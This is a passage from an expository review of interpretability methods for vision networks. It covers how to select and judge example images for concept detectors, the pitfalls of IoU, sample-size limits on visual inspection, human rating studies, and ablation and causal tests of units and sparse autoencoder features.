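The smoother mask makes the strongly activating image look much better than its score and the weakly activating one look somewhat worse. Drawing masks this way can therefore make a detector look too accurate on top-activating images. The effect is probably smaller on real maps, which have more positions, and Fong and Vedaldi describe their pictures as only slightly smoother. But a reader who compares a printed mask with a printed score could conclude that one of them is wrong.

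### A selection protocol

A researcher can avoid most of these problems by fixing the selection rule before looking at any pictures and by including the detector's failures.

1. Write down the probe dataset, the calculation that reduces a map to one number, the number of images in each group and the seed for random choices. Use images that played no part in fitting the detector or choosing its label.
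2. Rank all the images that contain the concept by per-image IoU, keep the zeros, and show one image from each tenth. Order images with equal scores at random. State how many scored 0 and how many of those had an empty mask.
3. From the images without the concept, show ten at random and the ten with the highest activations. State the share of all concept-free images in which the detector marked anything.
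4. Ignore the labels and show one random image from each of ten equal intervals of activation.
5. Draw the mask that produced the score, together with the outline of the reference mask, and put an unmarked copy beside it.
6. Under each image, print its per-image IoU, its activation and its position in the ranking. For an image without the concept, print the number of marked pixels instead of the IoU.
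7. Keep every image that the rule selects. If a label is wrong, point this out in the caption. Put any hand-picked examples in a separate figure.

This comes to 40 images per detector, or more than 10,000 for the 256 units of conv5, so a paper can illustrate only some of its detectors. A researcher can use decile sampling to choose these too, since picking the most impressive ones would bring back the original problem. Colin and colleagues did something similar when they asked people to describe autoencoder features in words. They ranked each model's features by how well participants could predict where the feature responds in a new image, then drew about 30 features at random from each tenth of the ranking.

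## Detector failures that inspection can reveal

Images where a detector fails show what kind of mistake it makes, which a single IoU score cannot, but they rarely reveal the cause. If a mask covers half a dog, the unit may respond only to heads, or the activation threshold may be too high to include the rest. Lowering the threshold would have different results in the two cases, so inspecting images is most useful for deciding what to measure next.

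### Strong responses to images without the concept

In AlexNet's conv5, the best single unit for "train" is unit 96. When Fong and Vedaldi ranked images by the unit's highest activation, the first image of a train came 27th. The unit's pooled IoU could not have revealed this problem, because they calculate it only over images that contain trains.

An invented example shows how much this can hide. Suppose 300 images each show a train covering 60 of the map's 169 positions, and the unit marks 30 positions in each image, 25 of them on the train. The pooled IoU over these images is 25/65, or 0.38. At the activation threshold, the unit marks about 50,000 positions across all of Broden, and only 9,000 of them are in these images. Adding the other 41,000 to the union lowers the IoU to 0.12.

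The learned combination of units did better. Fong and Vedaldi write that most of its top images make sense for "train", except the first and the fourth. They count buses and a washing machine as sensible because these look like trains. That fairly describes what the detector responds to, but a bus is still a false alarm for a detector named "train". Researchers should decide what counts as an error before looking at the images.

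Missing labels are another possible cause. Broden labels "railroad train" separately from "train", so an image could show a train and still count as having none. A person can check this quickly for the top 26 images. If the labels are right, the next step is to measure how often the unit marks anything in images without trains and to count how often each labelled object lies under those marks. A high count for "bus" would suggest the unit responds to long vehicles, while a high count for "track" would suggest it responds to a train's surroundings.

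### One unit that fits several concepts

Unit 66, the "farm animal torso" unit, scores about 0.2 for each of "sheep", "horse" and "cow". No single score shows that the unit also responds to the other two animals. A broader label would not score noticeably higher under Fong and Vedaldi's rule, because the pooled IoU for "sheep or horse or cow" must lie between the lowest and highest of the three scores if the animals appear in different photographs.

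Computing each score over all the animal images would reveal the difference. Suppose each animal appears in the same number of images, and in each image the animal covers 100 pixels and the unit marks 30, of which 22 are on the animal. On horse images alone, "horse" scores 22/108, or 0.20. Over all three kinds of image it scores 22/168, or 0.13, because the marks on sheep and cows now count as errors. The combined label still scores 0.20. To test the "torso" part of the description, a researcher could use Broden's part labels to check whether the marked pixels lie mostly on torsos rather than on heads and legs.

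Unit 248 is harder to name because its images, seen together, suggest that it responds to circular, swirling patterns, for which Fong and Vedaldi find no obvious label in Broden. Its scores in their supplement are 0.2816 for "labyrinth", 0.1842 for "swirly", 0.1801 for "bicycle", 0.1531 for "steering wheel" and 0.1510 for "paisley", so choosing the highest would label it a labyrinth detector.

The label "swirly" does not necessarily contradict them, because its score measures something different from the score for "bicycle". Texture labels cover whole photographs, so in a swirly image every marked pixel counts as correct and the union is the whole image. The score of 0.1842 means only that the unit marks 18% of the area of swirly photographs. This is about 37 times its average rate, so the unit does respond to these photographs, but the score is not evidence that it locates the swirls. A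 better test would compare its responses to drawings of rings and spirals with its responses to straight lines of the same thickness and spacing. If the unit responds to curvature, the straight lines should activate it much less.

Fong and Vedaldi found 13 units in conv5 that scored above 0.15 for more than one concept on both the training and validation images, so such units are not rare. Some of the concept groups are easy to explain. For example, unit 32 scored above 0.15 for "pool table", "swimming pool" and "aquarium", perhaps because it responds to blue or green surfaces.

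Bau and colleagues noticed similar cases in a GoogLeNet trained on places. Its second-best dog unit, with an IoU of 0.152, also responds to horses, and its second-best airplane unit, with 0.144, responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets. The best airplane unit in VGG16 has almost the same IoU, 0.150, but they report no such mixture for it. In their calculation, marking horses lowers a dog unit's IoU, but outlining dogs badly can lower it by the same amount.

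### When a person would choose a different name

Network Dissection labelled one conv4 unit in an AlexNet trained on places with the texture "chequered", while people in an earlier study had called it a "windows" detector. It labelled another unit in that layer "crosswalk", while people had chosen "horizontal lines". Bau and colleagues do not report the IoU of either unit.

Broden includes both "windows" and "windowpane", so a missing label cannot explain the first disagreement. Part of the reason may be that Bau and colleagues score each concept only on images with a label from its category. The score for "chequered" therefore comes from texture photographs, where the pattern fills the whole image, while the score for "windows" comes from a larger set of ordinary scenes that contain many other things. The higher score may reflect an easier set of photographs.

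"Chequered" and "window" may also both fit the same images, since many grids in photographs of buildings are windows. To choose between the names, a researcher needs images that show the pattern without the object or the object without the pattern, such as chequered tablecloths and single-pane windows. If the tablecloths activate the unit strongly and the single-pane windows do not, "chequered" is the better name. If only windows divided into panes activate it, neither name is specific enough.

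### Fitting a separate detector to each image

Sometimes a detector outlines a concept well in some images and poorly in others, with an obvious difference between the two groups. A "car" detector might work on parked cars that fill the picture but not on distant traffic. One cause may be that the detector has to use the same set of weights for both.

*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* examines this by fitting a separate concept vector to every image. For image i, with activation maps A_k and reference mask L_i, the vector is

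v_i = argmin_v Loss( σ( Σ_k v_k · A_k(x_i) ), L_i )

This is close to Net2Vec's training, except that it doesn't sum over training images or threshold the activations. The paper scales the maps and masks to 100 by 100 pixels, starts all the weights at zero and makes 50 passes. The resulting vector describes how the network separates this object from this background.

A clustering program then compares the vectors. It starts with each vector in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variation within groups. Cutting the resulting tree at some height gives clusters, and the average of the vectors in a cluster serves as a detector for that group of images.

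The clusters for "car" separated near, middle-distance and distant cars in DETR and YOLOv5, two networks trained to find objects. In four image classifiers, only the near and middle-distance clusters appeared. The paper suggests that the classifiers learned little about distant cars because their training photographs mostly show one object each, and that their deeper maps may be too coarse. Images of people formed clusters by activity, such as tennis, skiing and surfing.

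The clusters do not prove that a network has distinct internal categories for these groups. Clustering divides even a smooth range of distances into groups, and the researchers chose by hand where to cut the tree for "car". The backgrounds also influence the vectors, so the surfing cluster may reflect the water as much as the people.

A stronger test is whether the cluster detectors outline objects better than one detector for everything. The table gives mean IoU for 19 kinds of object in MS COCO, using a fairly deep layer of each network.

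| Detector | DETR | EfficientNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector fitted to the same image | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Best-matching cluster average | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Net2Vec | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Average of all the concept's vectors | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Best single unit | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The scores in the first row come from the images used for fitting, so they are closer to an upper limit than to a fair result. The comparison also favours the clusters, because it uses whichever cluster fits each image best. Even so, the cluster averages beat Net2Vec only in DETR and EfficientNet, and not in ViT, a vision transformer. The advantage of 0.04 or 0.05 in those two networks is therefore modest evidence that Net2Vec loses something by averaging. A fairer test would assign each new image to a cluster without using its reference mask.

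Clustering the vectors of several concepts together can also help explain false alarms. In DETR, some clusters mixed cars, trucks and buses. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* attributes this partly to the "truck" label covering vans, pickups and semi-trailers. When a "truck" detector marks vans labelled as cars, the cause may therefore be an unclear boundary between the labels as much as a fault in the network. Purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their cluster, is a simple measure of mixing. It was only 0.47 for MS COCO in EfficientNet's last layer.

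### Partial masks and masks that spill over

A mask that covers half of an object and nothing else and a mask that covers the whole object plus an equal area of background both have an IoU of 0.5. Pixel precision and recall distinguish them, because the first mask has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, while the second has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

Judging the size of such errors by eye is unreliable. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* remarks that people can barely see the difference between masks with IoUs of 0.4 and 0.8. This is plausible for small objects. If a round object has a radius of 10 pixels and the mask is a larger circle around it, the mask's radius is about 11 pixels at an IoU of 0.8 and about 16 at an IoU of 0.4.

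When a mask covers only part of an object, lowering the activation threshold is a quick first test. If the mask grows to fill the object before it spreads into the background, the threshold was too high. If it spreads into the background first, the detector probably responds to one part of the object, and the researcher can score it against part labels. For an autoencoder feature, other features may cover the rest of the object.

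If a vector fitted to the failed image alone outlines the whole object, the layer contains enough information to separate the object from that background, and the shared detector fails to use it. If the fitted vector also produces only a partial mask, that suggests a problem with the layer or the reference mask. The test is lenient, because a vector fitted to one image can rely on a difference that exists only in that image, such as the color contrast between a brown dog and green grass.

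A detector's predicted mask can spill past the object's edge because the activation map is coarse or because the detector responds to the object's surroundings. A coarse map usually adds a fairly even border, no more than about one grid cell wide. A researcher can widen the reference mask by that amount and count the false-positive pixels that remain outside it. If most of these pixels lie on grass beside a cow, the detector may have learned grass as part of the concept. The researcher can test this by placing cows on other backgrounds.

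Some masks are speckled with small, scattered patches. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* reports these grains in masks from the earlier layers of convolutional networks, which detect only simple patterns. In EfficientNet, the mean IoU of the fitted vectors was 0.60 in one of the layers with grainy masks and 0.54 in the last layer tested, where the grain had diminished. Someone choosing by IoU alone would therefore pick the grainy layer. Its score is probably higher because the last layer's coarser map lowers IoU more than the grains do. Scattered patches would make it harder to count objects but might hardly affect an estimate of their total area.

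### Errors in the reference mask

If a detector's mask looks right but has a very low IoU, that is a reason to check the reference mask. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* reports such a case in a collection of capybara photographs, where one reference mask covered only the animal's outline and not its interior. If the animal were a disc with a radius of 50 pixels and the outline were 2 pixels wide, a detector that marked the animal perfectly would have an IoU of 0.08.

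The paper found this mask by looking for outliers. For each image of a concept, it summed the distances from that image's vector to all the others, then inspected the images with the largest totals. This works because a vector fitted to a faulty mask has to separate the wrong pixels, which requires unusual weights. People need to check only the top of the list, so the method is efficient for large datasets.

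However, many outliers had correct labels. Some images showed only a small part of the object, such as a person's hand, and others were blurred or had a similar animal in the background. An evaluation should keep these hard examples, because removing every outlier would raise the score by deleting the detector's most informative failures.

The paper also reports regions that were labeled as two categories, such as "car" and "truck", although they showed one vehicle. To confirm an error of either kind, a second person should outline the object without seeing the detector's mask, and the researcher can then score the detector again. Correcting labels only where the detector did badly would bias the result upwards, so the check should also include a random sample of images with good scores.

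### Small objects without a mask

If a detector marks large objects and leaves small ones blank, the network may not represent the small ones, or the map may be too coarse to show them. The small objects may also be missing from the reference masks. On a 50 by 50 grid, each cell covers about 13 by 10 pixels of a 640 by 480 photograph. An object smaller than a cell can vanish when the program shrinks the mask, and then every detector scores 0.

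*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* fitted vectors to 950 images at several mask sizes and counted how many had an IoU of 0. These are the results for one layer of MobileNetV3, an image classifier.

| Size of masks | Mean IoU | Images with an IoU of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 0.65 | 4.2% |
| 100 × 100 | 0.66 | 0.8% |
| 150 × 150 | 0.65 | 0.2% |
| 200 × 200 | 0.64 | 0.0% |

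About 40 complete failures disappeared without a change in the network, while the mean IoU hardly changed. The paper attributes these failures mainly to reference masks so small that shrinking left them empty. A researcher should therefore count the empty reference masks before concluding that a detector misses small objects, and then report the share of complete misses separately for each object size.

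An object's size in the image can affect IoU more than whether the object was in the network's training data. None of the networks was trained on capybaras, but in EfficientNet's last layer the fitted vectors averaged an IoU of 0.75 on capybaras and 0.54 on the familiar objects in MS COCO. The capybara photographs are mostly close-ups of large animals in simple scenes, so the higher IoU is poor evidence that the network represents capybaras better than familiar objects such as cars.

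### Schwalbe's test of body parts at different sizes

Inspecting masks for arms and legs may give the impression that a detector works for people close to the camera but fails for those far away. Such a failure could be a safety problem in automated driving. Schwalbe tested whether AlexNet, VGG16 and Mask R-CNN represent body parts differently depending on a person's size in the image.

MS COCO marks people's joints but does not give their distance from the camera. Schwalbe therefore estimated each person's full height in pixels from the distances between joints, using standard body proportions. A limb that points towards the camera looks shorter than it is, so Schwalbe used the largest estimate when several were available. This gave three usable groups based on height relative to the image, 0.20–0.38 (far), 0.38–0.71 (middle) and 0.71–1.33 (close). Heights above 1 belong to people who are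 only partly in the picture. Every body part had more than 10,000 training examples and 300 test examples in each group.

The first comparison used detectors trained on people of all sizes and scored them separately on each size group. Schwalbe attributed the differences in score to the effect of size on IoU itself.

That effect can be very large. The reference masks for arms and legs are lines with a width of 2.5% of the person's height. In an image 400 pixels high, a far person 120 pixels tall has lines 3 pixels wide, and a close person 400 pixels tall has lines 10 pixels wide. If a predicted line has the right width w but lies s pixels to the side, its IoU is

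(w − s) / (w + s)

With an error of 2 pixels, the IoU is 0.20 for the far person and 0.67 for the close one. The network could locate both arms equally well and still appear three times as good at close range. But the same effect could hide a real weakness at long range, and Schwalbe does not calculate how large a difference to expect, so the first comparison is weak evidence for or against such a weakness.

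The second comparison largely avoids the problem. For AlexNet and VGG16, Schwalbe trained additional detectors, each on a single size group, and compared them with the all-size detectors on test images from that group. Both kinds of detector are tested on the same objects, so object size affects their IoU equally. If the networks represented far and close arms in unrelated ways, the specialised detectors should have done clearly better. Specialised training did not reliably raise the score and sometimes lowered it, which suggests that the networks represent far and close arms in at least partly the same way.

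Schwalbe also compared the weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the best layers, the specialised vectors had a similarity of more than 0.7 to the all-size vector, and the far group's differed from it most. This is high for vectors with hundreds of entries, but the angle between them could still be about 45 degrees. Some similarity is also expected because the all-size detectors' training images included those used for the specialised detectors.

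Another variation let the detector use a wider area of the map, matched to the expected size of the body part. This sometimes helped but rarely changed which layer was best. Schwalbe concludes that the representation of body parts is mostly independent of size.

The conclusion does not extend to the smallest people. Schwalbe could estimate a height for only about 46% of the annotated people, and the rest include very small figures and crowds, for which MS COCO has no joint positions. The near, middle and distant clusters for "car" are compatible with the result, because a similarity of 0.7 still allows such groups and the vectors fitted to single images also reflect their backgrounds.

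### From symptom to measurement

| What the viewer sees | Possible causes | Follow-up measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Strong marks on images without the concept | Response to similar objects or usual surroundings; missing labels | Check the labels, then count how often the detector marks concept-free images and what lies under the marks |
| Good masks for several concepts | A shared part or pattern; a broader category | Compare single and combined labels over all the images; score against part labels |
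| A pattern that suggests a different name | Pattern and object usually occur together; scores come from different images | Compare activations on images that show only one of the two |
| Good masks for some appearances and poor ones for others | One vector averages over different groups | Fit vectors to single images, cluster them and test each cluster's detector on new images |
| Mask covers part of the object | Response to a part; strict threshold; other features cover the rest | Calculate precision and recall, lower the threshold and score against part labels |
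| Mask spills into the background | Coarse map; response to surroundings | Widen the reference mask by one grid cell, then test other backgrounds |
| Small scattered patches | Layer too early for the concept | Repeat the fit in deeper layers |
| Convincing mask with a low IoU | Wrong or incomplete reference mask | Ask a second person to outline the object, then score again |
| Small objects left blank | Empty reference masks after shrinking; coarse map; weak representation | Count empty masks, report misses by size and compare detectors within one size group |

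## What inspection cannot establish

A viewer who finds a failure learns something definite about a detector, but finding none is much weaker evidence. Ten images may be too few to include a failure, a vague label can fit whatever the images show, and people readily see patterns even in images that a random direction selects. Even a detector that marks its concept perfectly can have no effect on the network's answer.

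### How often a detector fails

Suppose a researcher draws ten images at random from those that contain dogs, and a "dog" detector marks the dog acceptably in all ten. If the detector fails on a share p of all dog images, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^10

With p at 0.1 the probability is 0.35, so a detector that fails on one dog image in ten would pass more than a third of the time. To see which failure rates the sample rules out, the researcher finds the rate at which ten successes would occur only 5% of the time:

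(1 − p)^10 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most about 26%. It may well be far lower, but ten images are too few to establish that. For a larger sample of n images, n replaces 10 in the formula, and the upper limit is close to 3/n.

| Random images without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
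| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one of the ten images shows a failure, the limit rises to 39%.

The calculation assumes random images. Hand-picked ones give no limit, because an author who looks through 500 photographs can find ten good masks even if the detector fails on the other 490. Decile images don't fit the formula either. Fong and Vedaldi drop the images that score 0 before they sample, so complete misses cannot appear in their figures, however common they are. If they kept those images, a score above 0 for the lowest image displayed, a tenth of the way up the ranking, would mean that the detector completely missed the concept in fewer than 10% of the ranked images.

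Images of dogs also provide no evidence about false alarms, so measuring those requires a separate sample of images without dogs. If 59 such images produce no false alarms, the false-alarm rate could still be 5%, which may be too high. If only 1% of all photographs contain a dog, a detector with that rate would produce about five false alarms for every dog it found.

Small samples are still good at finding common failures. If a detector fails on 26% of images, a random sample of ten will include at least one failure 95% of the time. Failures that a program can recognise, such as an IoU of 0, don't require a sample because the program can count them over the whole dataset. People only have to look for failures that no score defines, such as a mask that follows a dog's shadow.

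Small samples also reveal more about a whole layer than about one detector. If a researcher picks 20 detectors at random, views ten random images for each and finds no failures, the average failure rate in the layer is probably below about 1.5%, although any one of the 20 could still fail much more often. Colin and colleagues similarly found, in a pilot for their study of how well people understand features, that testing more features stabilised a model's overall score more than repeating the test on each feature.

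### What agreement among viewers measures

People who look at the same images often agree on what a unit detects, and researchers have used this agreement to check automatic labels. The best-known example is the human study in *Network Dissection*, where Bau and colleagues tested the unit labels of an AlexNet trained on places.

The comparison labels came from an earlier study. Zhou and colleagues explain that three people had looked at each unit's top image patches, written a short phrase and stated their confidence. The researchers kept the most common phrase, or the one given with the most confidence if all three disagreed. New raters then judged whether each phrase was valid. The comparison included only the units whose phrases passed, which were 194 of the 256 at conv5.

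For each of these units, raters saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and voted yes or no on whether a given word or phrase described most of the patches. They saw a mix of human and automatic labels without being told which were which. For conv5, the acceptance rates were those given earlier, 71% for Network Dissection's labels and 91% for the human labels. In the three layers before conv5, they were 54–59% for Network Dissection's labels and 76–83% for the human labels.

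The selection of units favours the human labels, because it includes only units whose human phrase raters had already accepted. It also makes both percentages higher than they would be for the whole layer. If raters had rejected the automatic labels of all 62 excluded units, Network Dissection's rate at conv5 would have been 54%.

The question's wording is also lenient. A label describes "most" of 15 patches if it fits eight of them, so a unit could respond to something unrelated in the other seven and still pass.

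More seriously, such ratings cannot detect a label that is too broad. If a unit responds only to dogs, "animal" fits all 15 patches as well as "dog" does, and the raters never see the cats and horses that the unit ignores. More raters would not help, since they would all see the same patches. By contrast, IoU falls when a label is too broad, as it did when Oikarinen and colleagues added extra labels.

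Ratings do detect labels that are plainly wrong, which is probably what Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to know. To also test whether a label is too broad, a researcher could add random images that carry the label, whether or not they activate the unit. If the unit ignores half of all animal images, the chance that it responds to all of ten random ones is about 0.1%, so even a small sample would almost certainly show that "animal" is too broad.

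### Patterns in random directions

Viewers can also agree on a real pattern and still be wrong about what the unit does. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that a single neuron in BERT, a network that processes text, can appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. The same is true of linear combinations of neurons.

The study attributes the illusion partly to common text collections, which contain only a narrow range of possible English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Because the range is narrow, the sentences that activate a neuron most may share a subject only within that collection. Geometry can also mislead, because if similar sentences have similar activations, those farthest along almost any direction may well resemble each other.

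The same illusion seems likely with images, because photograph collections are also narrow and Szegedy and colleagues found shared themes along random directions in vision networks. The best reply is that IoU can detect a difference that viewers miss, since rotating the axes of AlexNet's conv5 removed most of its matches with concepts, but this supports the IoU score, not the pictures. A researcher who wants to rely on pictures can add a control by mixing the top images of real units with those of random directions and with random images, and hiding the source from the viewers. If viewers find patterns as often for random directions as for real units, the patterns are not evidence that the units are special.

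Scores need such a control too. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a test of sparse autoencoders in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of how networks store more features than they have units. In the test, autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Tests of human understanding

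A person who understands a feature should be able to predict its behaviour on new images. It is hard to design a test of this that people cannot pass without understanding the feature. In the two-image test described earlier, they could pass by ruling out the wrong answer.

This shortcut can change which network seems easier to understand. In earlier work with the same kind of test, people scored 83% for a ResNet-50 and 80% for a vision transformer. But the uninformative examples alone gave 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer. Relative to these baselines, the transformer did better, with a gain of about 26 points compared with 23 for the ResNet-50.

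Colin and colleagues therefore replaced the choice between two images with two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. Participants first saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, along with heatmaps of where the feature responds in the photographs. In one task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

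The table gives results for autoencoder features from six vision transformers, based on 13,400 responses from 377 people. A click score of 50 is chance level. Agreement measures how similarly different people described the same feature.

| Network | Click score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
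| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they located them least accurately and described them least consistently. A viewer's confidence that they understand a feature is therefore poor evidence that they do, at least when comparing networks.

The scores are well above chance, so people did learn something from the examples. Features confined to a small part of the image were easier to understand, which makes sense because a heatmap that covers half a photograph gives little guidance. But the click task only tests whether people know where a feature responds, and they can't answer that it won't respond at all. Someone who mistakes a dog feature for an animal feature would click on the dog and get full marks. Adding new images in which the feature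 is inactive, with "nowhere" as a possible answer, would catch this mistake.

### Removing units from a classifier

Even if people understand exactly what a detector responds to, the network may not use that detector. Freiesleben argues that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and if removing or changing it disrupts the concept's role in the network's predictions. IoU and example images are evidence only for the first condition.

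Researchers can test whether a network relies on a unit by forcing the unit's output to zero and measuring how the network's performance changes. The result depends greatly on which measure they use. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing one unit from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but sharply lowered accuracy on one class. Overall accuracy hides such damage because it averages over all the classes. If accuracy on one class falls by 50 points and the others do not change, the average falls by only 0.14 points.

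Freiesleben finds these results unconvincing. Removing a unit reduced accuracy on the affected class by around 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers from this that removing all 37 "airplane" units of a ResNet would probably have little effect on its ability to detect airplanes, although nobody had tested this.

In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from a VGG16 trained on the same 365 kinds of place. They ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on a given class. To avoid choosing and testing units on the same images, they ranked them on the training images and measured the effect of removal on other images. The class accuracy in the table is for telling ski resorts from all other places, where guessing gives 50%.

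| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | Not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The class accuracy averages performance on ski resorts and on other places. If the network rarely mistakes another place for a ski resort, an accuracy of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means about 7%. Removing 20 units therefore almost eliminated the network's ability to recognise ski resorts and barely affected the other classes. The same thing happened across all 365 classes, where removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average.

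This answers part of Freiesleben's objection. Removing one unit may have little effect because others provide similar evidence, but removing a group can severely impair the network. The labels also make sense, since the four most important units for recognizing ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

However, Bau and colleagues selected these units by how much damage removing them caused, not by their IoU. The experiment shows that a few units matter greatly for each class, but it doesn't show that the unit with the best IoU for "snow" is one of them. They report that units important to many classes tend to have a higher IoU than units important to one class or none. A high IoU is therefore a reason to expect that a unit matters, but it doesn't replace testing the unit by removing it.

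### Removing and activating units in an image generator

In a second experiment, Bau and colleagues used IoU to choose units in a network that generates pictures of churches from random numbers. They ranked one layer's units by overlap with trees in the generated pictures and set the top 20 to zero. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

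They also set 20 "door" units to a high activation at chosen places. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there had been a window, but hardly ever on trees or in the sky. The units evidently help draw doors, but their effect depends on the surroundings.

Here the scores identified units with a causal role, but nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help to draw trees. The result may not carry over to classifiers. In a generator, a unit's activation helps to produce the picture, so overlap with trees is already a hint of what the unit does. But a unit in a classifier can respond to a tree without affecting the classifier's answer.

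### Suppressing a discovered feature

The evidence is less favourable for features from a sparse autoencoder. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied a ConvNeXt that identifies 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained an autoencoder on the network's last 7 by 7 map and picked eight features that seemed to respond to recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 patches with the highest activations and compared two interventions.

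The first blurred the image around the patch, over an area of 3 by 3 map positions. The second left the image unchanged and set the feature to zero everywhere in the map. Each had a random control. The class score is the network's raw output for the correct aircraft, before it is converted to a probability.

| Intervention | Fall in class score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur around the feature's patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
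| Blur around a random patch | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero | 0.098 | 0% |
| Set a random feature to zero | 0.000 | 0% |

The features pointed to parts of the image that the network relies on, but suppressing the features themselves changed no predictions. Someone who saw only the patches and the blurring results could easily conclude that the network uses its "landing gear" feature to identify an aircraft, even though removing that feature makes almost no difference.

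One reason is that blurring removes far more. It removes everything the network detects in an area of 3 by 3 positions, or 18% of the map, including any other features that describe the same landing gear. The random control is also somewhat weak, because a random patch may show sky. Blurring a different part of the aircraft would be a fairer comparison.

Sharma suggests that the network combines evidence from many features, so removing one underestimates the concept's importance. The ski resort results make this plausible, and suppressing groups of related features would test it. The number of changed predictions is also an insensitive measure when the network is already confident. Suppressing the chosen features had a small but real effect on the class score, while suppressing random ones had none. Eight hand-picked features in one network are too few to generalise from.

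*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, distinguishes necessary features from sufficient ones. If removing a feature destroys some behaviour, the feature was necessary for it on the images tested, though another feature might compensate on different images. If adding the feature produces the behaviour, it was sufficient in that context. Sharma's result means that none of the eight features was necessary for the predictions tested, but strengthening one of them might still change an answer.

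### Information that the network does not use

A detector can even detect a concept in activations that no longer affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) demonstrates this with a vision transformer trained to count black squares and rectangles on an empty grid. Such a network produces its answer from the CLS token, an extra list of activations it keeps in addition to those for each image patch.

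Researchers fitted simple classifiers to predict the total count from the activations of a single patch. To test whether the network uses those activations, they copied them from its run on one image into its run on another and checked whether the answer changed. If the first image has two objects and the second has one, a change in the answer from 1 to 2 shows that the copied activations affect the count.

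In the final layers, the classifiers could recover the total count from a patch containing an object with over 90% accuracy, but copying that patch had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, they could recover the count only weakly, yet copying the patch changed the answer. Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images and found the same pattern.

Part of the result follows from the network's design. The answer depends only on the CLS token, so the patches cannot influence it after the last exchange of information between tokens. A detector fitted to patches at the end of such a network could therefore outline every object perfectly, even though the information it uses has no effect on the network's decision. The experiment used counts and artificial images, so it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary concepts.

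A strongly active feature can also lower the score for a class. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that in the late layers of a vision transformer, the most strongly active features no longer drove the classification and had become inhibitory. A viewer looking at the top-activating images for such a feature could identify its concept correctly but misjudge its effect.

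### Why a feature responds where it does

A mask's position can mislead in vision transformers too, because each layer mixes information from across the image. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature whose highest activation in one picture lies on the empty floor. They traced the activation back through the network to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. They call the feature "despair" because it responds when spilled pills appear with a frowning face.

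To check the tracing, the researchers added patches of the original image to a blank one, starting with those the tracing rated most important. This restored the feature's activation faster than adding the patches where the feature was most active. They then inspected 100 features in each layer and judged the location of the activation to be misleading for about 14% at layer 22, the worst layer, and for very few in the early layers. By the researchers' own judgement, then, the mask is in the right place for most features. The tracing also identifies only what causes a feature to respond, so finding out whether the network uses the feature requires a separate intervention.

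Another difficulty is that two features can respond to the same patches for different reasons, as when one depends on whether a pattern is present and another on how dense it is. Their top images and masks may be almost identical. Gu and colleagues separate such features by changing one and turning the result back into a picture. For a patch with activations h, in which feature k has the value z_k and the direction w_k, they calculate

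h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z_k · w_k

The factor γ scales the feature's contribution to the activations. A value of 1 leaves it unchanged, 0 removes it, and values above 1 increase it. A second network converts the altered activations into an image. The images that most activated one bird feature suggested that it responded to a pale tail, but it could also have been responding to the bird's pose or to its being in flight. Increasing the feature turned the tail white in the generated image.

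Gu and colleagues also gave these pictures to GPT-5.6-Terra in the prediction test described earlier. Adding them to the most and least activating images raised accuracy in seven of eight settings, such as from 73.0% to 74.8% for DINOv3 features on bird photographs. In the eighth, DINOv3 on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2%. The gains are small, perhaps because the least activating images had already ruled out many wrong interpretations.

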